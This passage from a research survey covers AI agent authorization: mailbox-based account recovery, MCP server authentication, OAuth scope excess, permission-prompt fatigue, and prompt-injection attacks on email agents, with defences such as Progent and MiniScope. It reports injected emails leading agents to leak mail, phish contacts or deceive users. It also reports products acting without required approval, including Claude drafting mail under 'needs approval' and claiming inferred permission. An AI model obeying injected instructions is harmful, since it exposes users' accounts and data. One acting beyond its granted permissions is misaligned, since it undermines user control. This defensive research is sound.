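*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) covered far more sites, but it counted login options and did not test resets. It used a program that looks for 43 signs of passkey support to scan the 100,000 most popular sites. Support was more common among the most popular of these, and the major providers mostly offered passkeys alongside passwords. Many sites therefore probably still have a password to reset, but the census did not measure how many of them accept email alone for a reset.

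They also found that many sites have no passkey login of their own but let users sign in through a provider that accepts passkeys, such as Google. A site that does this benefits from the passkey but also depends on the provider's account recovery procedure.

Rao and Sonkeri expect login methods to keep improving while account recovery still relies on email and text messages. The measurements from 2024 fit that forecast. They also show that sites can require a second factor in addition to an emailed link, so allowing recovery by email alone is a choice that sites could change.

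### What people have set up, and what they know about it

An agent's effective authority depends on the settings its user has chosen, while tests of sites show only which settings are possible. Büttner and Gruschka surveyed 94 Google users and 91 Apple users in January 2023, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Participants opened their account settings and reported what they found.

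Of the 94 Google users surveyed, 68% had turned on at least one multi-factor method, though only two used a security key. A 2015 study had put multi-factor use below 7%. Google began enrolling users automatically in 2021, which probably explains much of the increase. Recovery addresses had also become more common, rising from 17% of users in 2015 to 81% (76 of 94) in this survey. If a user lets an agent tidy her recovery mailbox, the agent may also be able to get into her Google account.

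The survey also helps explain why services keep several ways to get into an account. Ten Google users and 17 Apple users could have been locked out of their accounts by losing one thing, which in all but one case was their main phone.

Hammann and colleagues went into more detail in interviews with 20 people in February and March 2020. None had a complete picture of how their accounts were connected, and they underestimated the importance of their mailboxes and devices. The participants were between 19 and 40 years old, and most were interested in information security or studied computer science. People with less interest in the subject might well know less, although a sample of 20 can't establish this.

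One participant did not want anyone in their mailbox but was not very worried, since "there's nothing that I'm afraid they might read". This reasoning overlooks the other accounts that someone could get into through the mailbox. A person who thinks this way could easily connect an agent to their mail after considering only whether their messages are private.

Another participant, who was always logged in, asked what difference two-factor login would make. It may make no difference to an agent that uses an existing session. All 20 participants had at least one open session on an account that could be used to get into others, and two had six. They generally used two-factor login only where a service required it, as many banks do.

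Some participants had practical reasons for caution. One had moved to another country and lost the old phone number, then could not open either of two mailboxes for 30 days because both needed a code sent to that number. Six participants mentioned the risk of locking themselves out. Advice to add a second factor is more useful if it also covers a way to regain access that an agent cannot use, such as a spare security key or backup codes on paper.

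### What this means for an agent that can read mail

If a user has not turned on two-factor login, an agent that can read her mail and open web pages could probably get into her accounts at most large sites by resetting the passwords. The best estimate of how many sites depends on where the agent runs. Li and colleagues calculated 81.1% for an intruder who logs in from an unfamiliar place and learns the username only from the mailbox, which resembles the situation of an agent on a distant server. An agent in the user's own browser may already know her username and is on a device that the site recognizes, so the closer figure is the 89.1% of sites that accepted email alone.

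These are percentages of sites, so a particular user's accounts may look quite different. The researchers favoured large sites, mostly ones that English speakers can join for free. Li and colleagues found checks on unusual logins mainly at the highest-ranked sites, so smaller sites may have fewer of them. Smaller sites may also differ in ways that nobody measured. Banks are a clearer exception, since none of the six financial sites that Li and colleagues could examine accepted email alone, though six is a small sample.

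In their counts, Wang and colleagues did not consider checks on unusual logins, which could stop some resets. They also ignored open sessions, which let an agent into an account without a reset. For phones, they assumed that the holder can use everything on the phone, but an agent that controls the screen may be unable to provide a fingerprint.

An intruder who gets into an account cannot always take the most harmful actions. Li and colleagues examined what an intruder could do after a reset. Amazon asked for the full payment details again before it would ship to a new address, while eBay let the intruder change the address without further proof. A successful reset could therefore allow a fraudulent order at one shop but only a view of past orders at another.

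Mail providers could close many of these routes at once by asking for extra proof, such as a texted code, before showing a password reset message. Li and colleagues proposed this and built a working version with open-source mail software. The user would not have to change her settings at every shop and social network. The check would restrain an agent only if the provider also applied it to messages that programs fetch with access tokens, and if the agent could not read the texted code. The provider would also need to recognize reset messages reliably, because an agent could still use any that the provider missed.

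## What access agents are given in practice, and what users choose

A service can issue an agent a token that gives access to one folder for an hour. Whether agents hold such tokens depends on which credentials developers let a tool accept and what users approve. Researchers have measured both, but they know much more about the kinds of credentials agents use than about how much access those credentials give.

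### How tool servers check who is calling

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count. Its team is different from the Zhou and Zhang who surveyed access control. They used two search engines that index internet-connected machines to find servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol, which gave them 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly.

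Of these servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used a fixed key or token. Most of the open servers in the team's random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure probably overstates the risk. But one was a company's customer database, which let anyone who could connect search more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

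The shares also depend on the counting rule. The team counted every combination of internet address and port as a separate server, so a company that runs several copies appears several times. When they later reviewed 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand, they set aside 387 as duplicates. The search engines also miss servers that run on a user's own computer.

OAuth is less common in other samples. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing servers and found that 380 of them (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of these used fixed keys, and others required no credentials. Some of the fixed keys were predictable or even empty, so they did not keep anyone out. *From REST to MCP* (2025) examined the code of 87 projects that turn an existing web service into tools for agents. Of these, 48.3% used an API key (a fixed string that identifies the caller), 17.2% used bearer tokens and 10.3% used OAuth.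 Most of the projects also expose all their tools by default, so a user who connects one to let her agent look something up may give the agent every operation that the project covers and her key allows.

These samples differ too much to show whether OAuth is becoming more common, but they suggest that defaults matter more than individual developers' caution. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts an OAuth check in front of every server. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open, but only seven servers make up that share.

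Servers that use OAuth can still implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each. They could not test servers behind strict company access controls, which may be better protected. Of the 119 servers, 81 had access to another service on the user's behalf, so a flaw in one of them can expose the user's account at the other service, even if that service made no mistake.

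### What a token for one small job contains

A count of credential types does not show how much access each credential gives. Suppose an agent only needs to open an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) in one private GitHub repository. None of GitHub's older OAuth scopes covers issues alone, so the agent needs the "repo" scope. The user can instead create a fine-grained token and select its repositories and permissions one by one.

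| What the agent receives | OAuth scope "repo" | Fine-grained token for issues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | all that the user can reach, public and private | the one she selected |
| Issues | read and write | read and write |
| Code | read and write | none |
| Collaborators and webhooks | read and write | none |

(A webhook is a setting that makes GitHub notify another server when something happens.) Under the intersection rule, neither token lets the agent do more than the user could. But with the broad scope, an agent that misreads its task or follows a stranger's instruction can change the code of every project the user works on.

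A fine-grained token gives the agent far less authority than the OAuth token in this example, although it would fall under fixed keys and tokens in the counts above, the category that sounds less secure than OAuth. It is a fixed string that the user pastes into the agent's settings, and it is easier to steal than a short-lived token. A developer can combine the advantages of both kinds of token by registering a "GitHub App", which requests the finer permissions through a consent page.

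Even the narrower token allows more than the job requires, since permission to write issues also covers editing and closing existing ones. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that, in general, a scope specifies a kind of operation, whereas a task needs one operation with particular details. Structured permissions narrow the access only when those details are known in advance.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how much information broad scopes lose. Three people labelled what each of 120 agent tools could do, such as read, delete, send or spend. A program assigned each tool to a read, write or admin scope and tried to infer the tool's abilities from that scope. It got the main action right for 75.8% of the tools but the full set of labels for only 16.7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so scopes may describe everyday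 tools better than these figures suggest.

#### Is the excess measurable?

The direct way to measure excess access is to compare the scopes agents request with those their tasks need, but the available figures are about other kinds of automation and cloud accounts, not AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Some of the unused cloud permissions may still be necessary, such as those someone needs only once a year.

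*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) reports that Model Context Protocol applications often have excessive access to sensitive system resources. This finding concerns the machine the applications run on, not the scopes of a user's online accounts.

Excess access tends to persist because it seldom causes a visible problem. An agent that opens the issue it was asked to open and then stops has done its job correctly, even if its token allows much more. For this reason, Zhou and Zhang recommend that a benchmark also examine the permissions an agent left unused, since a normal run will not reveal them.

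### What the products let a user choose

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried the permission settings of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Two were Anthropic's Claude and Claude Cowork, which works on a user's files. The others were OpenAI's programming agent Codex and two modes of ChatGPT.

In ChatGPT's chat mode, users had to approve each action that a permission covered and could not do so in advance. The researchers found no permissions to set in agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer. Without asking, the agent did things that required approval in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. A user who had restricted ChatGPT's connection to her mail could therefore still have given it broader access through the browser.

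Claude offered three settings for each permission: always allow, needs approval and blocked. Under "needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool. Claude Cowork had no control for withdrawing access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but reopening an old session restored it.

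Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from outside, and companies change them often. Only six of the 21 research proposals they reviewed clearly let a user change or revoke a permission later, which suggests that academics have neglected this even more.

### How people decide what an agent may see

Better controls would help only if people used them to grant less. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the tool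 did not need.

People's choices varied sensibly by subject. They chose "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. They were also careful with obviously sensitive data, sometimes too careful. They withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases where the task required it.

Sharing too much was nevertheless much more common than sharing too little. 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once, and nobody made the appropriate choice every time. Some of the oversharing came from misunderstanding the task. Participants shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed a tool needed it, but they also shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

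The researchers decided which data each tool needed, and a person may have good reasons to share more. The scenarios were hypothetical, so careless answers had no consequences. On the other hand, the study began with privacy questions, which tend to make people more cautious, and every permission question included a warning that the assistant might ask for too much.

#### Can a model predict the answers?

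Wu and colleagues then built a model to make these decisions for users, based on each user's earlier answers and those of similar participants. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but the test included only "always" and "never" answers and left out every case in which someone wanted to be asked again.

Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 granted access, so always granting access would have been right 69.3% of the time. The model did slightly worse, at 66.9%, when it had none of the participant's earlier answers. With the participant's full history, it was clearly more accurate than always granting access, but it still allowed 15.2% of the requests that the participant had refused. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the participant.

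These errors matter more than the overall accuracy suggests, because access to data is hard to take back once a tool has it. Even perfect predictions would repeat the user's mistakes, so an assistant for someone who habitually shares unnecessary data would also share it, and would do so faster than the user.

### Rules that users write in advance

Another approach is to let users set lasting rules. Yan recruited people who did not work in software and had them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of these. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those goals, although no attacker was involved.

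One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. After planned exclusions, 113 participants remained.

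| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about these actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap from the model-reviewed group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

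The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. Some approvals contradicted what the same person had said before the simulation. Under their "ask" rules, participants were asked about 56 cases in which the assistant wanted to take an action they had said it should never take, and they approved 24.

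The categories were broad, which gave people a reason to hesitate before choosing "never". "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested. But this doesn't explain the choices for private information, where "never" would have blocked only actions the user had not requested in the simulation. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they did not know in advance what the assistant would try to read.

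It is less clear why they approved so much. Selection may explain part of the difference in approval rates, because people who would have refused an action could set "never" and then saw no prompt. But selection cannot explain the lower share of actions blocked, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Fatigue also seems unlikely, because this group saw fewer prompts than the people who approved every action. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the study did not test this. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, though the result was similar among the original participants alone.

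A rule about "deleting" also needs software that can recognize which tools delete things. Yan built a program that used a language model to classify tools from their names and descriptions. In a simulation using this program, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. The participants' results did not depend on the program, but a real product would need something like it.

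### Do people stop reading the prompts?

If most rules end in a permission prompt, their protection depends on how users respond to it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes "consent erosion", in which users click "allow" out of habit until an agent can do much more than they intended. This account of the threat is plausible, but it isn't a measurement.

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that repeated requests lead people to stop paying close attention. It reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic published this figure to justify letting a model review most actions instead of the user, and the company benefits when its agents work longer without interruption.

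Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. According to the website Hyrax, the same company's data show that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. People may read a plan more closely than a single command, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

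A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command among ordinary ones. Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the low rate at the start suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem and that many people could not tell from a command what it would do.

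Yan's participants did better. Those who had to approve or refuse each action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, but they had only 18 decisions to make, each with a plain-language description. The two tests differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap comes from clearer wording and how much from shorter sessions.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that another Anthropic study found new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant it more freedom as they gain experience. Experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe to delegate, or they may have grown tired of approving each action.

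## Controlled experiments on attacking and limiting agents

When an agent runs without approvals, the model may decline to follow a stranger's instructions, or something outside the model may stop the action. Researchers can measure both protections by sending an agent hostile messages and counting how often the attacks succeed. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the rates below describe earlier systems and are not estimates for current ones.

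### Attacks on real email agents

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, attacked email applications that anyone can install, using mailboxes they had set up for the purpose. (This is a different team from the one that studied which data people share with assistants.) They searched GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers publish software and models, and found 104 candidates. They kept the 63 in which a language model could operate a connected test mailbox and complete the task under study. Of these, 50 had both an official public page and a history of numbered releases, so most were more than demonstrations. But the sample includes only projects that a keyword search can find, so it is weak evidence about large companies' closed mail assistants.

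The attacker in this study knows only the victim's email address. He has no password and no access to her computer, and the attack starts when her agent reads his message. The team gave him four goals and defined success by what an outsider could observe:

- Theft of private mail succeeded if a particular message arrived in the attacker's inbox.
- Phishing succeeded if one of the victim's contacts received the attacker's link from her address.
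- Deception succeeded if the agent gave the user the attacker's text when she asked to read her latest email.
- Disruption succeeded if at least ten new drafts appeared or chosen messages disappeared.

In the latest version of the study, the controlled trials used six models and agents built with four common software frameworks. There were 480 trials, with five messages for each goal and model. The attacks succeeded in 353 trials (73.5%), with rates ranging from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek V3.2. Simple attacks that told the agent to do something else succeeded in only 5% to 8% of trials, and the best of the other methods reached 33%. An agent can therefore look safe when it is tested only with older attacks.

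The team's 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 69.4% to 77.3%. They calculated it as if the trials were independent, but they used the same 120 messages on all four frameworks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

#### All 63 applications

Wu and colleagues tested the 63 applications only for the theft of private mail, and they kept trying until an attack worked. Every application eventually leaked the message with every model. The 378 combinations of application and model took 696 attempts, so about 54% of attempts succeeded, compared with 77% for the same goal in the controlled trials. The 100% success rate across applications therefore assumes an attacker who can write again after a failure. This is realistic for email, although a user might notice the second or third strange message.

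They then used only GPT-5.2 and tried ten mail providers, again succeeding in every case. The total of 870 tests seems to include 63 results twice, because Gmail with GPT-5.2 appears in both series with the same number of attempts.

Six of the 63 applications included in the total require the user to confirm sensitive operations, so the theft in those six may have depended on somebody approving it. Confirmation helped in the controlled trials, where 12 of the 127 failed attacks ended with the agent asking for confirmation or further authorization. Another seven failed because the agent lacked a tool or permission that the attack needed.

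#### What the attacker gained, and what stopped him

Within the application's permissions, a successful attacker could make the agent search the mailbox, show the user a message, write drafts, and send or delete mail. Searching and sending are enough to find a message and forward it to an outsider.

Warnings in the agent's instructions and special formatting of untrusted text left the attack success rate at 71% to 73%. Detection models for injected instructions were little better. AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's behaviour with the user's task before the agent acts, reduced the rate to 37.5%, and Progent, a system of rules for tool calls, reduced it to 26.7%.

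The team's own defence blocked all 480 attacks. It checks an email's claims about the state of the mailbox against the mail provider's records, then checks whether the proposed action fits the user's task. This is a good fix for the weakness these attacks exploit, but an attack that makes no such claims would have to get past only the second check. The result also does not show how many legitimate requests the defence would refuse.

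Wu and colleagues notified 67 vendors, of which 22 acknowledged the risk. The flaws they had confirmed were still unrepaired when they published.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) placed a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The checkpoint compares every tool call and its arguments (details such as the recipient of a message) with a list of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

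A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, then determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls allowed by rules *P*, a change to *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change needs approval, including one that removes one permission and adds another. Attenuation applies the same principle to tokens instead of rules.

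In the example that Shi and colleagues give, a user asks her agent to carry out the tasks listed in a particular email:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of her recent messages, posted to her account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up her Slack details and posting. These rules allow new calls, so they need approval.
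3. The agent looks up her Slack name, and the rules narrow automatically so that it can post only to her.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent obeys and tries to send an email, but no rule allows it to send mail, so the checkpoint blocks the call.
5. The agent posts the summary to Slack, which the rules allow.

The new permissions in step 2 and the attack in step 4 both come from the text of an email. If the model had also proposed a rule for sending mail, the solver would have flagged the rule, but whoever approves the change would have had to know whether the request was legitimate, because the solver can't determine that.

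#### Results on older models

Most of the tests of Progent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both as the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten other scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their users' tasks with Progent as without it.

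In these tests, the software imitated a careless user by approving every proposed expansion, so the solver's guarantee had no effect. The low attack rates came from the good rules GPT-4o wrote, so they are impressive but depend on the model.

Refusing all expansions made attacks even rarer, but it also stops tasks like the one above, whose needs become clear only as the work proceeds. No attacks succeeded when a human reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. That reviewer followed the researchers' assumptions about a security-conscious person, who would never allow unrestricted payments or add a malicious address, whereas many participants in Yan's study were less careful.

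Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so a user would see few requests for approval. The amount of extra computing is harder to judge. Progent runs a model after each tool call to check whether the rules need to change, which adds work to every step of a long task.

Shi and colleagues also tried attacks designed to make the model loosen the rules, and the success rate rose only slightly. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time even without Progent and 0.5% with it. A more resistant model leaves fewer attacks for a defence to stop, which is one reason a low final success rate may be weak evidence of how well the defence works.

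### MiniScope: the smallest permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's permissions using the OAuth scopes that services already offer. It records which operations each scope allows and treats a scope that allows more as more sensitive. When an agent submits a plan, an optimization program selects the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every operation in the plan. MiniScope then prompts the user for any permission she has not already granted. It keeps the access tokens and forwards permitted requests to the service, so a hostile agent cannot get a token with a harmless plan and then use it for something else.

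In one example, a user asks her agent to answer an email about an event and say that she is free on Friday. The agent plans to list and read her messages. MiniScope prompts her for read-only access to Gmail, and she agrees. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, so the agent adds sending and deleting to its plan. MiniScope now prompts her for full access, including deletion. She refuses, and the task ends.

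The refusal saves the email, but her reply never goes out. A user who cares more about the reply might approve the request, and the agent could then delete the email. MiniScope shows the user a request for an action that would otherwise be hidden, but this helps only if the user reads the request.

#### What the tests measured

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with the real permission lists of ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and requests written by a language model. They measured the size of the permissions, the delay and the number of questions to the user. They did not measure the attack success rate, so MiniScope has no figure to compare with Progent's 1.0%.

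MiniScope added little delay. Requests that involved several services took 4.91 seconds on average without it and 5.23 seconds with it, not counting the time a user needs to answer. When GPT-5 chose the permissions instead, the same requests took 20.5 seconds, and each cost about six cents more.

To estimate the burden on users, the team simulated three months of Gmail requests. Users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of them, depending on how cautious the user was. One simulated user always chose "always allow", which gave the agent every permission it asked for, and saw no more questions after the first few requests.

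#### Excess access in real products

The team also checked whether ChatGPT and Claude requested more permissions for their connections to other services than the advertised features needed. They did for six of the connections.

| Connection | Operations allowed by the requested permissions | Operations allowed by the smallest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
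| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google's file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

For Gmail, the excess permissions included changing and deleting messages, although ChatGPT's interface advertised only reading. These 2025 figures are direct evidence of excess access in widely used AI products, although the companies may have changed the permissions since. The figures compare the permissions with everything a connection can do, so the excess for a single task would usually be larger.

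Claude's connection to Gmail requested no more permissions than it needed, but its 32 operations still covered reading mail, including password-reset links. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope does not stop misuse of a permission the user has granted.

A task may have more than one smallest set of permissions, because two sets of scopes can each be enough for it with neither contained in the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope settles such cases with its cost model and does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. The task alone then does not determine the choice, which also depends on the designers' judgement of how much harm each scope could do.

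### Tokens matched to the task

MiniScope needs a plan before it can select permissions. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes a design by El Helou and colleagues that starts from the task instead. It selects scopes whose meaning matches the task and issues a token for them.

Suppose a user asks her agent to summarize this month's invoices. The system compares her request with the descriptions of the available scopes and issues a token that lets the agent read invoices. If one invoice contains an instruction to pay a different account, the agent may try to obey, but the payment service rejects the request because the token has no scope for payments. If the system had matched the user's request to a broader scope that included paying invoices, the service would have accepted the payment request.

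The weak point is matching scopes to the task. The closest measurement comes from Zhu and colleagues, who asked five language models to choose the smallest sufficient scopes for a plan. The task was easier than El Helou's in one respect, because the models saw the exact operations instead of having to infer them from the user's words. The commercial models chose correctly 70% to 83% of the time and the open ones 20% to 34%. MiniScope's own solver defined the correct answers, so MiniScope was correct by definition in this comparison.

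The models also differed in how many unnecessary operations they allowed. For requests across several services, the smallest sufficient permissions covered about 30 operations on average. The scopes that GPT-5 chose allowed 1.12 times the necessary number, or roughly four extra operations, which may still matter if one of them deletes files. Qwen3-30B, an open model, allowed 2.19 times the necessary number, or about 36 extra operations.

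Some errors instead left the agent without a permission it needed. The models made mistakes with Outlook's scopes "Mail.Read" and "Mail.ReadWrite" because "Mail.ReadWrite" sounds as if it includes everything in "Mail.Read", but in Microsoft's list it does not.

A related system, CAPMAS, puts the selected scopes in a macaroon, which cannot correct a scope that was too broad at the start.

### SUDP: a custodian performs one approved operation

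Zhou and Zhang explain that in SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of one operation. A custodian, which withholds the credentials from the agent, carries out only an operation that matches that description.

Suppose a user asks her agent to reserve a picnic spot. The agent finds one and proposes paying City Parks 50 dollars. The user approves the payment, and the custodian logs in to the payment service and pays. If a malicious web page then causes the agent to request 50 dollars for another recipient, the custodian finds no matching approval and refuses.

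This addresses a problem that remains with Progent and MiniScope, where one permission may cover many actions, but it requires a separate approval for every new operation. An experiment would therefore have to measure both how often people approve a wrong description and how often the custodian refuses a mismatched request. It would also have to test whether the agent can reach the account another way, such as through a reset link.

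### SEAgent: rules about sequences of actions

SEAgent is designed to prevent privilege escalation (gaining powers that nobody granted). It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces fixed rules that an agent cannot waive. According to Zhou and Zhang, SEAgent records interactions between agents as a graph and looks for patterns that the rules prohibit.

Suppose a user asks one agent to read her mail and another to manage her files, and the two may message each other. A stranger's email tells the mail agent to ask the file agent for a contract and forward it to him. Each step is permitted on its own. A check on the whole sequence can refuse the last step, because the graph connects the stranger's email to the request for the contract and then to a message leaving the organization. If the user had asked for the contract herself, the graph would not have that connection and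 the message could go out.

The refusal depends on a record of every step. If the file agent puts the contract in a shared folder and the mail agent picks it up there, a monitor that records only messages between agents will miss the connection. A useful measurement would include such indirect transfers and count legitimate sequences that resemble an attack.

Zhou and Zhang compare these designs by what they control and what they depend on, not by attack rates. This is reasonable because the systems intervene at different points, and the measured rates for Progent show why a simple ranking would mislead.

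### One defence, three results

The same defence performed very differently in the hands of different researchers:

| | AgentDojo | ASB | Email agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | six later models |
| Attacks that succeeded without a defence | 39.9% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded with Progent | 1.0% | 3.9% | 26.7% |
| Reduction | 97% | 94% | 64% |

The AgentDojo and ASB results come from Shi and colleagues, and the email-agent results come from Wu and colleagues. The attack on the email agents was new and made for email, whereas AgentDojo's attacks are older and cover many kinds of task, so the later models were not necessarily easier to fool. Each team also set up Progent itself, and its performance depends on the rules in force and on who approves changes.

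Progent's own results range from 1.0% to 26.7%, so a difference of a few percentage points between two defences tested on different benchmarks is not meaningful. Teams using the same benchmark may also run it differently. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because they considered such attacks outside Progent's purpose. They also corrected the scores for a third attack by hand, because AgentDojo counted an attempted tool call as a success even when Progent had blocked it. Both decisions are defensible, but a team that did neither would report a higher attack success rate for the same defence.

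The field has no agreed criteria for making such choices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that tests of least privilege (granting only the permissions a task requires) measure false refusals, the burden on users and delay as well as blocked attacks. A test that counted only blocked attacks would give a perfect score to a system that refuses everything.

### Wrong rules and missing checks

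A defence can fail because its rule allows the harmful action or because the action is never checked against it. These failures need different fixes, but a single success rate doesn't show which one occurred.

In the ASB tests, Progent's checkpoint worked throughout, and most failures came from wrong rules. The attackers' tools had names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools, and the model's rules allowed them. When Shi and colleagues wrote rules by hand, knowing which tools to trust, the attack success rate fell to zero. The same kind of failure occurs with MiniScope when an agent uses a granted permission for a different message or recipient, because the action still passes the check.

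Better rules do not help with actions that never pass through the checkpoint. Progent checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an agent from telling the user something false. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies this as a primary limitation, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge it. They also explain that when Progent is installed as a relay between the agent and outside tool servers, it does not check the agent's built-in tools.

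This may explain much of Progent's weaker result on email agents, where 128 of the 480 attacks (26.7%) still succeeded. Deception, the goal that needs only a false answer to the user, had succeeded 95 times without any defence. If Progent prevented none of these, they would make up about three quarters of the remaining successes. The totals for the six models are consistent with this, because each model had fewer successful deceptions without a defence than successful attacks with Progent, but other combinations of goals would give the same totals. If the explanation is right, Progent stopped most of the theft, phishing and disruption, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were of a type it was never designed to prevent.

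Many agents have no check on individual tool calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, which by default let a developer choose an agent's tools but do not authorize each use of them. An agent with a tool for sending mail can then send anything to anyone. Removing the tool prevents this, but it also prevents the replies the user wanted.

### Effects that remain possible

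Benchmarks usually count the harmful actions that an agent took, but Zhou and Zhang would also examine the unauthorized effects that remained possible. If *E* is the agent's effective authority and *G* is everything the user authorized for the task, the remaining exposure is

*E* \ *G*,

the effects that are in *E* but not in *G*.

Suppose two mail agents, both meant only to read, each resist all 100 attack messages in a test. One has the 50 Gmail operations that ChatGPT's connection allowed, and the other has only the 32 that reading required. If a later attack succeeds, only the agent with 50 operations can delete the user's mail. A test that counted what each agent could still do after a successful attack would have revealed this difference without having to find a message that worked.

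Even if 480 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who emails 10,000 mailboxes would get into about 60 of them. Whatever the rate, removing an unnecessary permission limits what the attacker gains from each mailbox.

An agent's exposure grows over time if it keeps permissions it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the permissions that agents retain after use, distinguishes authorizing each action from maintaining least privilege over an agent's whole period of operation. In MiniScope, the simulated user who always chose "always allow" granted permissions that were each necessary when the agent asked for them but stayed in place after the task that required them had ended. An experiment that stops when the agent finishes its task would not measure this added exposure.

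Remaining exposure is harder to measure than attacks because the researcher has to decide what the user authorized, and the user's request may be vague. The effects also differ in importance, so a list is more informative than a count. For a mail agent, finding *E* also means running the access-graph procedure from the mailbox and including every service that would send a reset link there.

### Account recovery and inherited sessions

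The tests of email agents, Progent and MiniScope did not measure how often an agent, or an outsider steering it, gets into a second account through a recovery message.

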